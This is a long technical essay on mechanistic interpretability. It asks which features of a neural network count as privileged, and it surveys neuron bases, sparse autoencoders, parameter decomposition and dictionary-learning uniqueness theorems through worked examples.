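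Geiger and colleagues test this view on a circuit for hierarchical equality. One of its two inner variables records whether the first pair matches, and the other already holds the final answer. After a translation, the circuit counts as implementing an algorithm that checks each pair separately. But to make the algorithm treat the first pair as matching, we have to fix the circuit's first variable and also replace the rule that computes the second variable, so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit checks each pair separately. Geiger and colleagues think that this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that a true claim about implementation may explain very little. They think that what more an explanation needs depends partly on the interpreter's goals.

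This position is consistent, but it makes a successful search much less informative. In the OR example, the interpreter really can control the network, but only by first working out the right answer for each swap and choosing an activation that produces it. Most of the knowledge needed for that control is in the map. If a network can count as implementing an algorithm this easily, finding the algorithm there doesn't show that its variables are privileged features of the network.

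## What could make a feature privileged within the network

In Lewis's theory, the perfectly natural properties give every interpreter the same starting point. Physics supplies them for the world as a whole, but it helps little with a neural network, because the same network can compute the same thing on very different chips. If a network has privileged features, something about its weights and activations has to single them out.

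The simplest candidates are the units that engineers build networks from, such as neurons and attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another). In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reject both as the natural parts of a network because both are often polysemantic, meaning that a single unit has several unrelated roles. Neurons do, however, have a special status in one respect.

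### Axes and rotations

Suppose a layer passes two numbers to the next layer, which only takes weighted sums of them. We can rotate the activation $\mathbf{h}$ by any angle, with a rotation $R$, and adjust the next layer's weights $W$ to undo it:

$$W\mathbf{h} = (WR^{-1})(R\mathbf{h})$$

The network still computes exactly the same function, so nothing about the computation makes the original two axes special. Researchers say such a space has no privileged basis.

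When a layer applies ReLU to each neuron, we can't freely rotate its activations. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). We can still renumber the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the network's output. Apart from these changes, the layer has one special set of axes, which doesn't depend on the interpreter's choices.

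A privileged axis may still carry a mixture of properties. The neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests lies on such an axis, but few people would call that mixture a natural property. Transformers also pass information between layers through a shared channel, the residual stream, to which layers connect by weighted sums. The neurons' privileged axes don't extend to this channel, so features there must be privileged for some other reason, if they are privileged at all.

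### Readable and used

A neuron in a later layer first takes a weighted sum of the activation. Any property that a weighted sum can pick out is therefore available to the network in one step, which is a reason to treat linearly readable properties as privileged.

This test excludes few properties. The four texts about football and cooking, at the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), can be grouped into 16 sets. A weighted sum with a threshold can separate 14 of these sets from the remaining texts. The exceptions are the set containing French football and English cooking, and the set containing the other two texts. The properties "French", "football" and "French football" all pass, and so does "anything but an English recipe". The test gets weaker with more dimensions. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a weighted sum can normally divide 1,001 activations into any two groups, so reading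 a property this way is meaningful only if the same weighted sum also works on new text.

A network may not use a property that a classifier can read from its activations. Joshi and colleagues say that if a classifier can predict from an activation whether a model will refuse a request, we may conclude that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. They also mention cases where a classifier reads a concept accurately, but pushing activations along the classifier's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

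Causal use is a stricter test than readability. In the XOR network from the previous section, the later layers depend only on $|h_1 - h_2|$, so adding the same amount to both hidden numbers changes their sum but not the output. The network therefore uses their difference but not their sum, although the sum is also readable. This is a fact about the network, but it isn't enough to choose between the early and late algorithms.

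Whether part of a network counts as used can also depend on what else we change. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, but removing only one shifts the output by 3.

### What survives a change of coordinates

Perhaps a privileged feature should stay the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the function the network computes. This would rule out features that exist only because of the coordinates we chose for the activations.

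Sparse autoencoders don't automatically meet this requirement. Suppose we shrink the language number in the football network from ±1 to ±0.01 and multiply the next layer's weights for it by 100. The network's answers don't change. But an SAE that ignores language now has a squared error of only 0.0001 on that number instead of 1, so training gives it far less reason to represent language. (Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. This rules out most stretching of this kind but not rotation.)

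The product of weight and activation stays the same when the coordinates change, since 100 × 0.01 equals 1 × 1. What later weights read from an activation is therefore the same in any coordinates, which suggests looking for features in the weights. But requiring features to be the same in any coordinates isn't enough to favor one list of features over another. If language and subject meet that requirement, so does everything we can define from them, such as whether a text is in French and about football.

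### The giraffe example

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gives an example where these tests produce different answers. A network draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers work out the request and summarise it in fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw a picture from those variables, with no computation specific to giraffes. Bushnaq expects that an SAE trained on the second half would still find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger one would find "fat giraffe".

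Both lists do well on the easier tests. A weighted sum can probably pick out giraffes as well as it can pick out furriness, because giraffes have extreme settings on some variables. Pushing the activation towards the giraffe's settings also makes the drawing more like a giraffe, so the animal list passes a simple causal test.

The two lists differ in how well they let us predict what the network will draw from unfamiliar settings. If someone sets the fifty variables to values suitable for a unicorn, the network draws one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. An interpreter who knows what the variables do can predict this. A sum of several animal latents might rebuild the unicorn's activation, but we couldn't predict the picture from the labels "horse" and "goat".

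The last candidate is a short description, and which features give the shortest one depends on what we describe. Suppose the training images show 1,000 standard animals and each of the fifty variables takes 8 bits to write down. Writing out an activation takes 50 × 8 = 400 bits, while naming one of 1,000 animals takes about 10. The animal list itself takes 1,000 × 400 = 400,000 bits, but using it saves 390 bits per image, so it shortens the total description after about 1,030 images. The list is therefore better for describing a large collection of activations for these animals. But a description of the drawing algorithm has to explain what later layers do with each of the fifty numbers, and adding a list of animals only makes it longer.

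One reply is that language models, unlike the drawing network, handle a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time. A dictionary of limited size can't devote 1,000 latents to animals if fifty will do, because it needs the rest for other tasks. This makes the problem less likely in practice, but the reply depends on the dictionary's size, which the experimenter chooses.

### Looking for parts in the weights

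Parameter decomposition applies the idea of a short description to the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of parts that gives the shortest description of its behaviour on each input, on average over the training data. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the search cheaper and less sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a third version to a complete small language model. It works as follows:

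1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$, plus a small remainder. Each part responds to the amount of its input direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ in the activation and adds a matching amount of its output direction $\mathbf{u}_c$.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each part is for a given input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply every part by a number $m_c$ that may lie anywhere between its importance and 1:

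$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top, \qquad g_c(x) \le m_c \le 1$$

4. Adjust the parts so that the network's output hardly changes, both for random choices of $m_c$ and for choices that a search procedure makes to do as much damage as possible. At the same time, keep the number of important parts per input low.

An unimportant part can thus be on, off or partly on, in any combination with the others. This condition prevents the method from building a lookup table, with one part per training text that reproduces the right output for that text alone, because switching on the parts for other texts makes the output wrong.

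The same condition also rules out a "giraffe" part. Switching that part on for any other animal would have to make no difference, which normally means that its input direction is orthogonal to every other animal's activation. With far more than fifty animals, the other animals' activations usually span all fifty dimensions, so no such direction exists.

Excluding "giraffe" doesn't guarantee that the method finds furriness. In the football network, suppose one matrix passes on the two numbers for language and subject unchanged. We can split it in two ways:

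$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first split has one part for language and one for subject, and every text needs both. The second split, with input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), needs only one part per text, even if all later layers handle language and subject separately. Its first part matters only for French football and English cooking, one of the two sets that linear readability excluded.

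The method generally has trouble with features that are always in use. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the method's developers agreed that it would have trouble separating several mechanisms in one layer if all of them are active on every input.

### What the decompositions found

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. An average of 205 were important at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Others performed one function across several attention heads. For example, two parts, both important on nearly every token, worked together to direct attention to the previous token in several heads. This supports the view that heads are not the network's natural units.

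Larger SAEs tend to divide broad latents into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition didn't do this when the researchers raised the number of available parts from half to four times the original number. Each version used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts. In a second check, only 2.7% of the parts in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for a method similar to SAEs. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because parts from different versions rarely matched closely.

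Goodfire, the company behind the work, says that parts meeting its conditions give confidence that it has found "real, computational structure". In the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious. They think there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions and no single true set of mechanisms. When they repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.52 for input directions and 0.48 for output directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained parts.

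The condition on unimportant parts also held only up to a point. The researchers searched for harmful combinations and measured how far the model's predictions moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. The predictions moved by 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers don't think complete resistance to such a search is desirable, since a long enough one can exploit random interference that never matters in normal use.

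Separate runs agreed more when the search was narrower. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) looked only for the parts that process chosen inputs and grouped everything else into one large remainder. They chose two lines of Python code, which the same four-layer model completes with "np" and "pd". Runs from two random starts found very similar parts, especially in their input directions. In a twelve-layer model, they swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts. The model then completed each line with the other's abbreviation and behaved almost the same as before on other text. The method was not trained to make this swap possible, so the result is good evidence that the parts capture real connections.

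But Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that these parts are not identical to those from a full decomposition, because they cover only the activations that the chosen inputs produce. The network may also have backup mechanisms that the method misses. The researcher's choice of inputs therefore affects which parts the method finds, even though the weights stay fixed.

A matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to choose among them. Each part switches on together with one latent of a sparse dictionary, and the parts must reproduce the matrix's output. The method worked on single matrices in models with up to about 8 billion parameters (Qwen-3-8B). To test how coherent each part's examples were, a language model tried to pick out an added example that didn't belong. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the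 time for this method and 20% for Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing.

There is less reason to think that these more interpretable parts are the network's own. Cao and colleagues left out the condition that unimportant parts can be on or off in any combination, because it gave mixed or negative results in their tests. Without that condition, the method can again produce a "giraffe" part. If the dictionary has a giraffe latent, a part that switches on only for giraffes can perfectly reproduce the matrix's output for them.

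### Three explanations of modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. It is one of the best-studied tasks in interpretability, and a small transformer that learned it did so in a way that researchers, as Sharkey and colleagues note, understood only in retrospect. The network places each number $a$ on a circle by storing $\cos \omega a$ and $\sin \omega a$, where $\omega$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. To find the position of a sum, it needs

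$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

A layer of ReLU neurons carries out this step, though ReLU doesn't multiply. Lawrence Chan describes three successive explanations. He and his collaborators first checked every possible input and concluded that the layer multiplies the cosines and sines, but they didn't explain how. Chan later suggested that the layer uses the identity $xy = (x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$ and approximates the squares with straight segments. The third explanation was that the neurons together approximate an integral.

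A simplified version shows how this works. Give each neuron a phase $\phi$, let it compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\omega a+\phi)+\cos(\omega b+\phi))$, and let it add to the score of each possible answer $c$ with weight $\cos(\omega c+2\phi)$. With many neurons and evenly spread phases, the total score is proportional to

$$\int_0^{2\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\omega a+\phi)+\cos(\omega b+\phi)\big)\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac43\,\Big|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

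The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one sample to the integral, and no neuron multiplies anything or computes a square.

All three explanations agree about what enters the layer and what leaves it. The circles are readable, and moving a number around its circle should change the answer. The explanations differ on the steps in between, and evidence can help settle which is right. If the layer multiplied exactly, the score wouldn't depend on $a-b$, whereas the integral makes the score weaker for some values of $a-b$. The first explanation also required checking every pair of numbers, while the third derives the result from a rule. So some explanations of a layer can be better than others, although agreement about a network's features can still leave the computation between them unexplained.

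### Circles and curves

The circle also shows that a feature may need more than one dimension. Storing a position as a cosine and a sine requires two axes, but the same two axes rotated together would describe the circle equally well. The plane and the order of the numbers around the circle are better candidates for privileged structure than either axis.

Joshua Engels and others found similar structures in language models, including circular representations of the days of the week that the models use when they calculate with days. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in several dimensions. Sparse latents divide this curve into overlapping ranges. Each latent reasonably describes the line's approximate length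 so far, but the list of latents doesn't show that the model represents length as one continuous quantity. Attention heads transform this quantity as a whole to estimate the space remaining.

Parameter decomposition can represent such features by grouping several one-directional parts into a larger one. Bushnaq and colleagues group parts that tend to be important together. A setting that they say they didn't tune carefully controls how large the groups become, so it partly determines how many dimensions a mechanism appears to have.

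### From memorised cases to computational units

Chan proposes placing features on a spectrum. At one end, each feature is a memorised case, such as one particular French match report. In the middle, features sort inputs into groups that the network treats alike, such as all French football. At the other end, features are the basic units of the network's algorithm, which might be language and subject. As an SAE grows, its latents may correspond first to the basic units, then to the groups, and eventually to individual texts, with one latent for each.

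Chan thinks all three kinds can be useful. If a network treats all French football reports alike, a researcher can test the group instead of every report. Memorised cases may also be the right description of facts with no pattern behind them, such as celebrities' birth dates, in which case they are the basic units. So where a feature should lie on the spectrum depends partly on the network. But outside small models trained on algorithmic tasks, Chan knows of no features that we can definitively call basic units of the computation.

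### Whether the computation consists of features

The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would explain the network completely.

One argument against it comes from Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system follows a rule without containing any statement of it. If we explain how a chess player finds a legal move by saying that they picture the board, we still have to explain how they find a legal move on the imagined board. The explanation must eventually end in a process that simply produces the right moves. Similarly, we can learn from a feature for Arabic text that a network distinguishes Arabic, but not how it does so.

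The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reason need not be in any single variable. This example is less convincing for language models because AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network. The modular addition layer is a closer comparison, since we could list what every neuron in it responds to and still miss that the neurons' contributions add up to an integral.

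The layer's inputs and outputs are still features, but the strong hypothesis is that features are all there is to the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their diagrams of a model's parts, which show how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them.

### The choices that remain

The candidates disagree most clearly about the giraffe network:

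| Candidate | What it favours in the giraffe network | What the interpreter has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron axes | Whatever each neuron responds to | Nothing, once the network is built |
| Linear readability | Both the fifty variables and many animals | Which images to test |
| Causal use | The fifty variables, if unfamiliar settings count | Which changes to make |
| Surviving changes of coordinates | Either list | Which inputs the function must stay the same on |
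| Short description | Animals for familiar activations, the fifty variables for the algorithm | What to describe and how to measure length |

Neuron axes depend least on interpreters' choices, but they often represent mixtures of features. The other candidates come closer to meaningful features by relying on a chosen set of inputs, kind of intervention or measure of simplicity. Joshi and colleagues compare the interpreter to someone with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals one that was already there. Similarly, the interpreter's choice of interventions limits which features they can discover, but it doesn't create those features.

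A measure of simplicity is harder to treat this way, because changing it can change which decomposition is best. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part's computation is. They also haven't settled how much interference an unimportant part may cause. They suggest asking which parts researchers will realistically want to remove, and on which inputs. This brings the interpreter's purposes into a method for finding the network's own mechanisms. An interpreter can choose how much detail to keep based on those purposes, but a list of familiar animals still won't predict the unicorn case.

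## Sparsity as a test of naturalness

Lewis judged an interpretation by how well it fits and how natural its properties are. A sparse autoencoder's loss has a similar form, in which reconstruction error measures fit and the sparsity penalty takes the place of naturalness. Anyone who trusts this loss to find a network's real features assumes that the natural features are those that describe each activation with the least total activity or the fewest active latents.

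The theory is somewhat plausible, because any one text concerns only a few of the things a language model represents, and superposition works only if most features are absent most of the time. But on Lewis's measure, a property is less natural the longer its definition, whereas the sparsity penalty depends only on the use of latents, so adding a latent to the dictionary doesn't in itself increase the penalty.

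### Blue squares

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, show what this leads to with an example of three colours and three shapes. Suppose a layer has six perpendicular directions of length 1, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. One dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape. Another has a latent for each of the nine colour-shape combinations, pointing along the diagonal between the two directions.

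| | Six separate latents | Nine compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Total activity | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The penalty favours the compound latents, and no dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly could score better. When all directions have length 1, the total activity can't be less than the length of the activation, just as a route with several legs can't be shorter than the straight line. The activation for a blue square has length √2, and the compound latent reaches this minimum. To reach the minimum for every activation, a dictionary needs a latent pointing in each activation's direction. With unlimited latents, the penalty therefore favours a dictionary of memorised cases.

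A small dictionary reverses the result, so which list is better depends on the dictionary size the experimenter chooses. Suppose there is room for only six latents, and a dictionary of compounds leaves out blue square, red circle and green triangle. The best substitute for blue square is the sum of one third of the activations for blue circle, blue triangle, red square and green square, which leaves a squared error of 2/3. If all nine figures are equally common and λ is 0.1, the average loss for the six compounds is about 0.38, of which 0.22 comes from error. The average loss for the six separate latents is 0.2, all from the penalty.

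As in the football example, neither result tells us which list the network uses, because that depends on the later layers.

The example is also unusual because colour and shape are always equally strong. If an activation contains blue at strength 1 and square at strength 0.5, the blue-square latent alone reconstructs it with a squared error of 0.125, while the two separate latents reconstruct it exactly. Theorems about when a dictionary is unique rely on this kind of variation in the relative strength of features.

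### When only one dictionary fits

Mathematicians studied this problem, called dictionary learning, before anyone applied it to language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data point is a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions from a fixed list of $m$. They ask when this is the only list of $m$ directions, up to order and scale, that can rebuild every data point using at most $k$ at a time. Data can't determine order or scale, because renumbering the directions, or doubling one and halving its activity, leaves the sums unchanged.

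An example in which the strengths of colour and shape vary shows how a list of directions could be unique. The activations for blue squares fill out part of one plane, and those for blue circles part of another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the blue direction. With enough data, any other list that uses two directions at a time must reproduce the same planes. Hillar and Sommer prove that, if every pair of directions occurs, reproducing the planes fixes the directions. Their result has three kinds of condition.

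Sparsity limits how many directions each activation can use. If an activation could use as many directions as the layer has dimensions, any full set of independent directions could reconstruct every activation, and there would be no reason to prefer one set over another.

**Independence.** No two different codes with at most $k$ active directions may produce the same activation:

$$A\mathbf{a}_1 = A\mathbf{a}_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{a}_1 = \mathbf{a}_2$$

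Here $A$ is the list of directions and $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ are codes. The condition is equivalent to any $2k$ of the directions being linearly independent. Suppose a dictionary contains directions for French, football and the diagonal between them. The activation (2, 1) is 2 units of French plus 1 of football, but it is also 1 unit of French plus √2 of the diagonal. Both codes use two latents, so even with the dictionary fixed, we can't say which latents describe the text.

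The sparsity test needs enough varied samples. In the original colour-and-shape example, we can add any vector $\mathbf{v}$ to every colour direction and subtract it from every shape direction. Each figure has one colour and one shape at equal strength, so $\mathbf{v}$ cancels and the six new directions rebuild all nine figures exactly. If the colour and shape strengths vary independently, $\mathbf{v}$ no longer cancels.

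Hillar and Sommer show that $k+1$ random samples from each possible combination of $k$ directions are enough, for a total of

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

For six directions used two at a time, this is 3 × 15 = 45 samples. For 4,096 directions used ten at a time, it is about 4 × 10³⁰, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, where roughly $m \log m$ samples suffice for $m$ directions, or about 34,000 for 4,096. But those results assume that chance determines which directions are active, and they don't cover superposition.

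Sparse coding has also worked on real data. It usually finds short, edge-like patterns in small patches of photographs. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16 patches into half as many numbers. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked random, but its codes matched those from the original patches. Superposition also compresses many features into fewer dimensions, so the result gives some reason to hope that sparsity can separate them.

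### Whether activations meet the conditions

These theorems assume that the data are sums of a few parts. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that we should expect this. On their account, a few hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, generate each input. A network trained to classify the inputs recovers these variables up to a linear transformation, and sparse coding can then separate them. In an image model, they found that adding the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gave a result close to the activation for a picture of both.

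Klindt and colleagues admit that the assumption of hidden variables is somewhat controversial, and compare it to positing an ideal Platonic reality. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that most work on uniqueness makes this kind of assumption. Neither these uniqueness results nor Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that such features exist.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a version for SAEs that doesn't require us to know the number of features or the probabilities with which they occur. It has four main conditions, all of which a language model might break:

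| Condition | Why the theorem needs it | How a language model might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Each activation contains few features | Otherwise many mixtures rebuild the same activation | Hundreds of features may be present at one token |
| A feature is usually strong when present | Faint features are hard to isolate | Some features may always be faint |
| Any two features rarely occur together | Features that always occur together can't be separated | Every text about dogs is about animals |
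| Directions are nearly perpendicular | Similar directions are hard to tell apart | Related concepts may have similar directions |

The third condition is very strict. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as this share approached 1/16. With a million features, the limit would be one in a thousand. If 1% of the text is in French, then about 1% of the activations that contain any unrelated feature will also contain the French feature, which is ten times the limit. The condition therefore rules out any common feature, as well as pairs that often occur together, like dog and animal. It is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, so recovery may still succeed when the condition is violated,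 but it is no longer guaranteed.

When the conditions hold, the smallest adequate set of features is approximately unique up to order and scale, although a larger dictionary can split each feature into several. Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training procedure finds the features if their directions are random. Guarantees about training are rare, and ordinary training may do worse. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that an SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly without recovering interpretable features, and that training can settle on solutions whose latents mix unrelated concepts.

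Researchers can't check the conditions directly, because they don't know the true features. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) checks sparsity and near-perpendicularity on a language model's SAE, using the learned dictionary in place of the true one. But a dictionary of compounds could pass such a check. Any two of the nine colour-and-shape compounds are independent, so they satisfy the independence condition when one is active at a time, even if the network's own features are the six colours and shapes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents and no reconstruction error must satisfy the independence condition. The proof doesn't apply to SAEs for large language models, because they do have reconstruction error.

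Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask only whether separate training runs give the same result, which avoids the need for true features. They prove that runs can agree on the dictionary and still differ, because for some dictionaries two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different latents, as with the two codes for (2, 1). They also point out that dictionaries often contain pairs of opposite directions, like French and English in the football example, because standard latents can't be negative. These pairs break the independence condition.

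Their modified SAE allows latents to have negative activity. They then check independence only for combinations of latents that appear in the data, which is much easier than checking every possible combination. The trained dictionaries approximately passed this check, and separate runs agreed more closely than those of standard SAEs. Nelson and colleagues treat such agreement as necessary for recovering true features, but it can't be sufficient, since every run might find the same compounds.

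### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues repeat an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) splits into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to replace a general latent with narrower ones. Suppose every base64 activation is the sum of a general base64 direction and one of three subtype directions, all mutually perpendicular and at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each direction has four latents and a total activity of 2 on every input. A dictionary with one latent per subtype, each pointing along the sum of the general direction and that subtype's direction, needs only three latents and has a total activity of 1.41. If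 each input belongs to exactly one subtype, the general latent becomes redundant once the dictionary has enough latents to cover every subtype.

Feature absorption affects a general latent that stays in the dictionary. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define it as the failure of a latent for a broad concept to activate on some examples of a narrower concept that the broad one includes. They explain it by the extra cost of activating both latents. For example, let a text about any animal contain the animal direction, and let a text about dogs also contain a second, perpendicular direction. Two dictionaries of the same size rebuild both kinds of text exactly:

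| | Animal latent and extra dog latent | Animal latent and diagonal dog latent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on a text about cats | 1 | 1 |
| Activity on a text about dogs | 2 | 1.41 |
| Is the animal latent active on dogs? | Yes | No |

If a fifth of the animal texts are about dogs, absorption reduces the average activity on animal texts from 1.2 to about 1.08. The animal latent then responds to every animal except dogs. With colours and shapes, a small dictionary preserved the separate latents because the compounds needed more latents. Absorption needs no extra latents, so limiting the dictionary's size doesn't prevent it.

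How often latents split depends on the method. Splitting affected more than half of the parts from the SAE-like method that Bushnaq and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues found more stability when they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, so at most about 30% can have split and stayed split.

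Peng and colleagues expected this stability because of what they call the recovery principle. They assume that activations are sums of a few features and that an SAE may use as many latents per input as there are features. Under these and further conditions on the data, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will approximately recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will add rarer ones.

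They illustrate the principle with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which also requires a word for "no sidewalk". The person is then no better off than with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

A hierarchical version of the principle predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this on prefixes, geography and species. For every level of each hierarchy, recovery was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, and some broad latents disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones. SAEs trained on different kinds of text also shared 26% to 59% of their latents. The overlap for principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't require sparsity, was mostly zero and never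 above 15%.

These results seem to conflict with Leask and colleagues' argument because the two groups consider different measures of sparsity. Leask and colleagues consider a penalty on activity, which is always lower for a compound than for its parts. Peng and colleagues' theorem instead fixes the number of latents that may be active. If two are allowed, using "blue" and "square" instead of "blue square" carries no extra penalty, and nine compounds take up space that a limited dictionary could use for something else. The right number depends on how many true features an input contains, which nobody knows, though Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest that it needn't be exact. Their tests also concern embeddings rather than a layer in the middle of a network, and matches between dictionaries don't show that a network computes with the features.

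### The geometry that each design assumes

SAE designs also differ in which activations a single latent can pick out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each design finds only concepts with a certain geometry. They describe an encoder as a linear step followed by a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in some permitted set. In a ReLU design, this is the set of codes with no negative numbers. In a TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ highest values, at most $k$ numbers may be above zero. The permitted set determines the region of activations where each latent can be active, and therefore which concepts a latent can match:

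| Design | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, and JumpReLU (ReLU with a higher threshold) | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts with curved or enclosed regions |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts point in different directions and all need the same number of dimensions | Concepts that need more or fewer dimensions than the others |

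Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at strengths 1, 3 and 5. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 4 activates only for the concept at 5, but no single latent can activate only for the concept at 3. TopK encoders use the same number of latents for every input, so they have trouble with a mixture of simple and complex concepts. For example, the days of the week form a circle that needs two dimensions, while other concepts need only one.

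Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that SAEs failed to identify concepts that broke the SAEs' assumptions. They then designed SpaDE, an SAE for concepts with curved boundaries and varying dimensions, which found concepts that the others had missed. They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". This is a claim about recovery, since an SAE can miss a concept only if the concept exists independently of the SAE's design.

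A group of latents can separate some concepts that no single latent can. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from the other data only if the concept's convex hull (the smallest convex region containing it) doesn't overlap the convex hull of everything else. A group of latents that must all be active can separate the concept as long as no other data lie inside the concept's convex hull. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial two-dimensional data and scored how well latents matched a concept that no single latent could separate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best single latent in a ReLU SAE scored 0.41 and a group of four scored 0.85.

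Such groups can represent only convex regions, so if SAEs mostly find convex concepts, that isn't evidence for Gärdenfors's view that natural concepts are convex.

### What a one-step encoder can find

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE may fail to find the right code. Traditional sparse coding searches for the best combination of directions separately for each data point. A standard SAE instead computes all its latents in a single step, using one weighted sum and one threshold per latent. Nelson and colleagues think this computation is probably too simple to reproduce the solutions that uniqueness theorems describe.

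Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. Their directions point up, down to the right and down to the left, at 120 degrees to one another, and their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so we can subtract 0.3 from each strength without changing the activation:

| | Up | Down right | Down left |
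|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sparsest exact code | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Output of the one-step encoder | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

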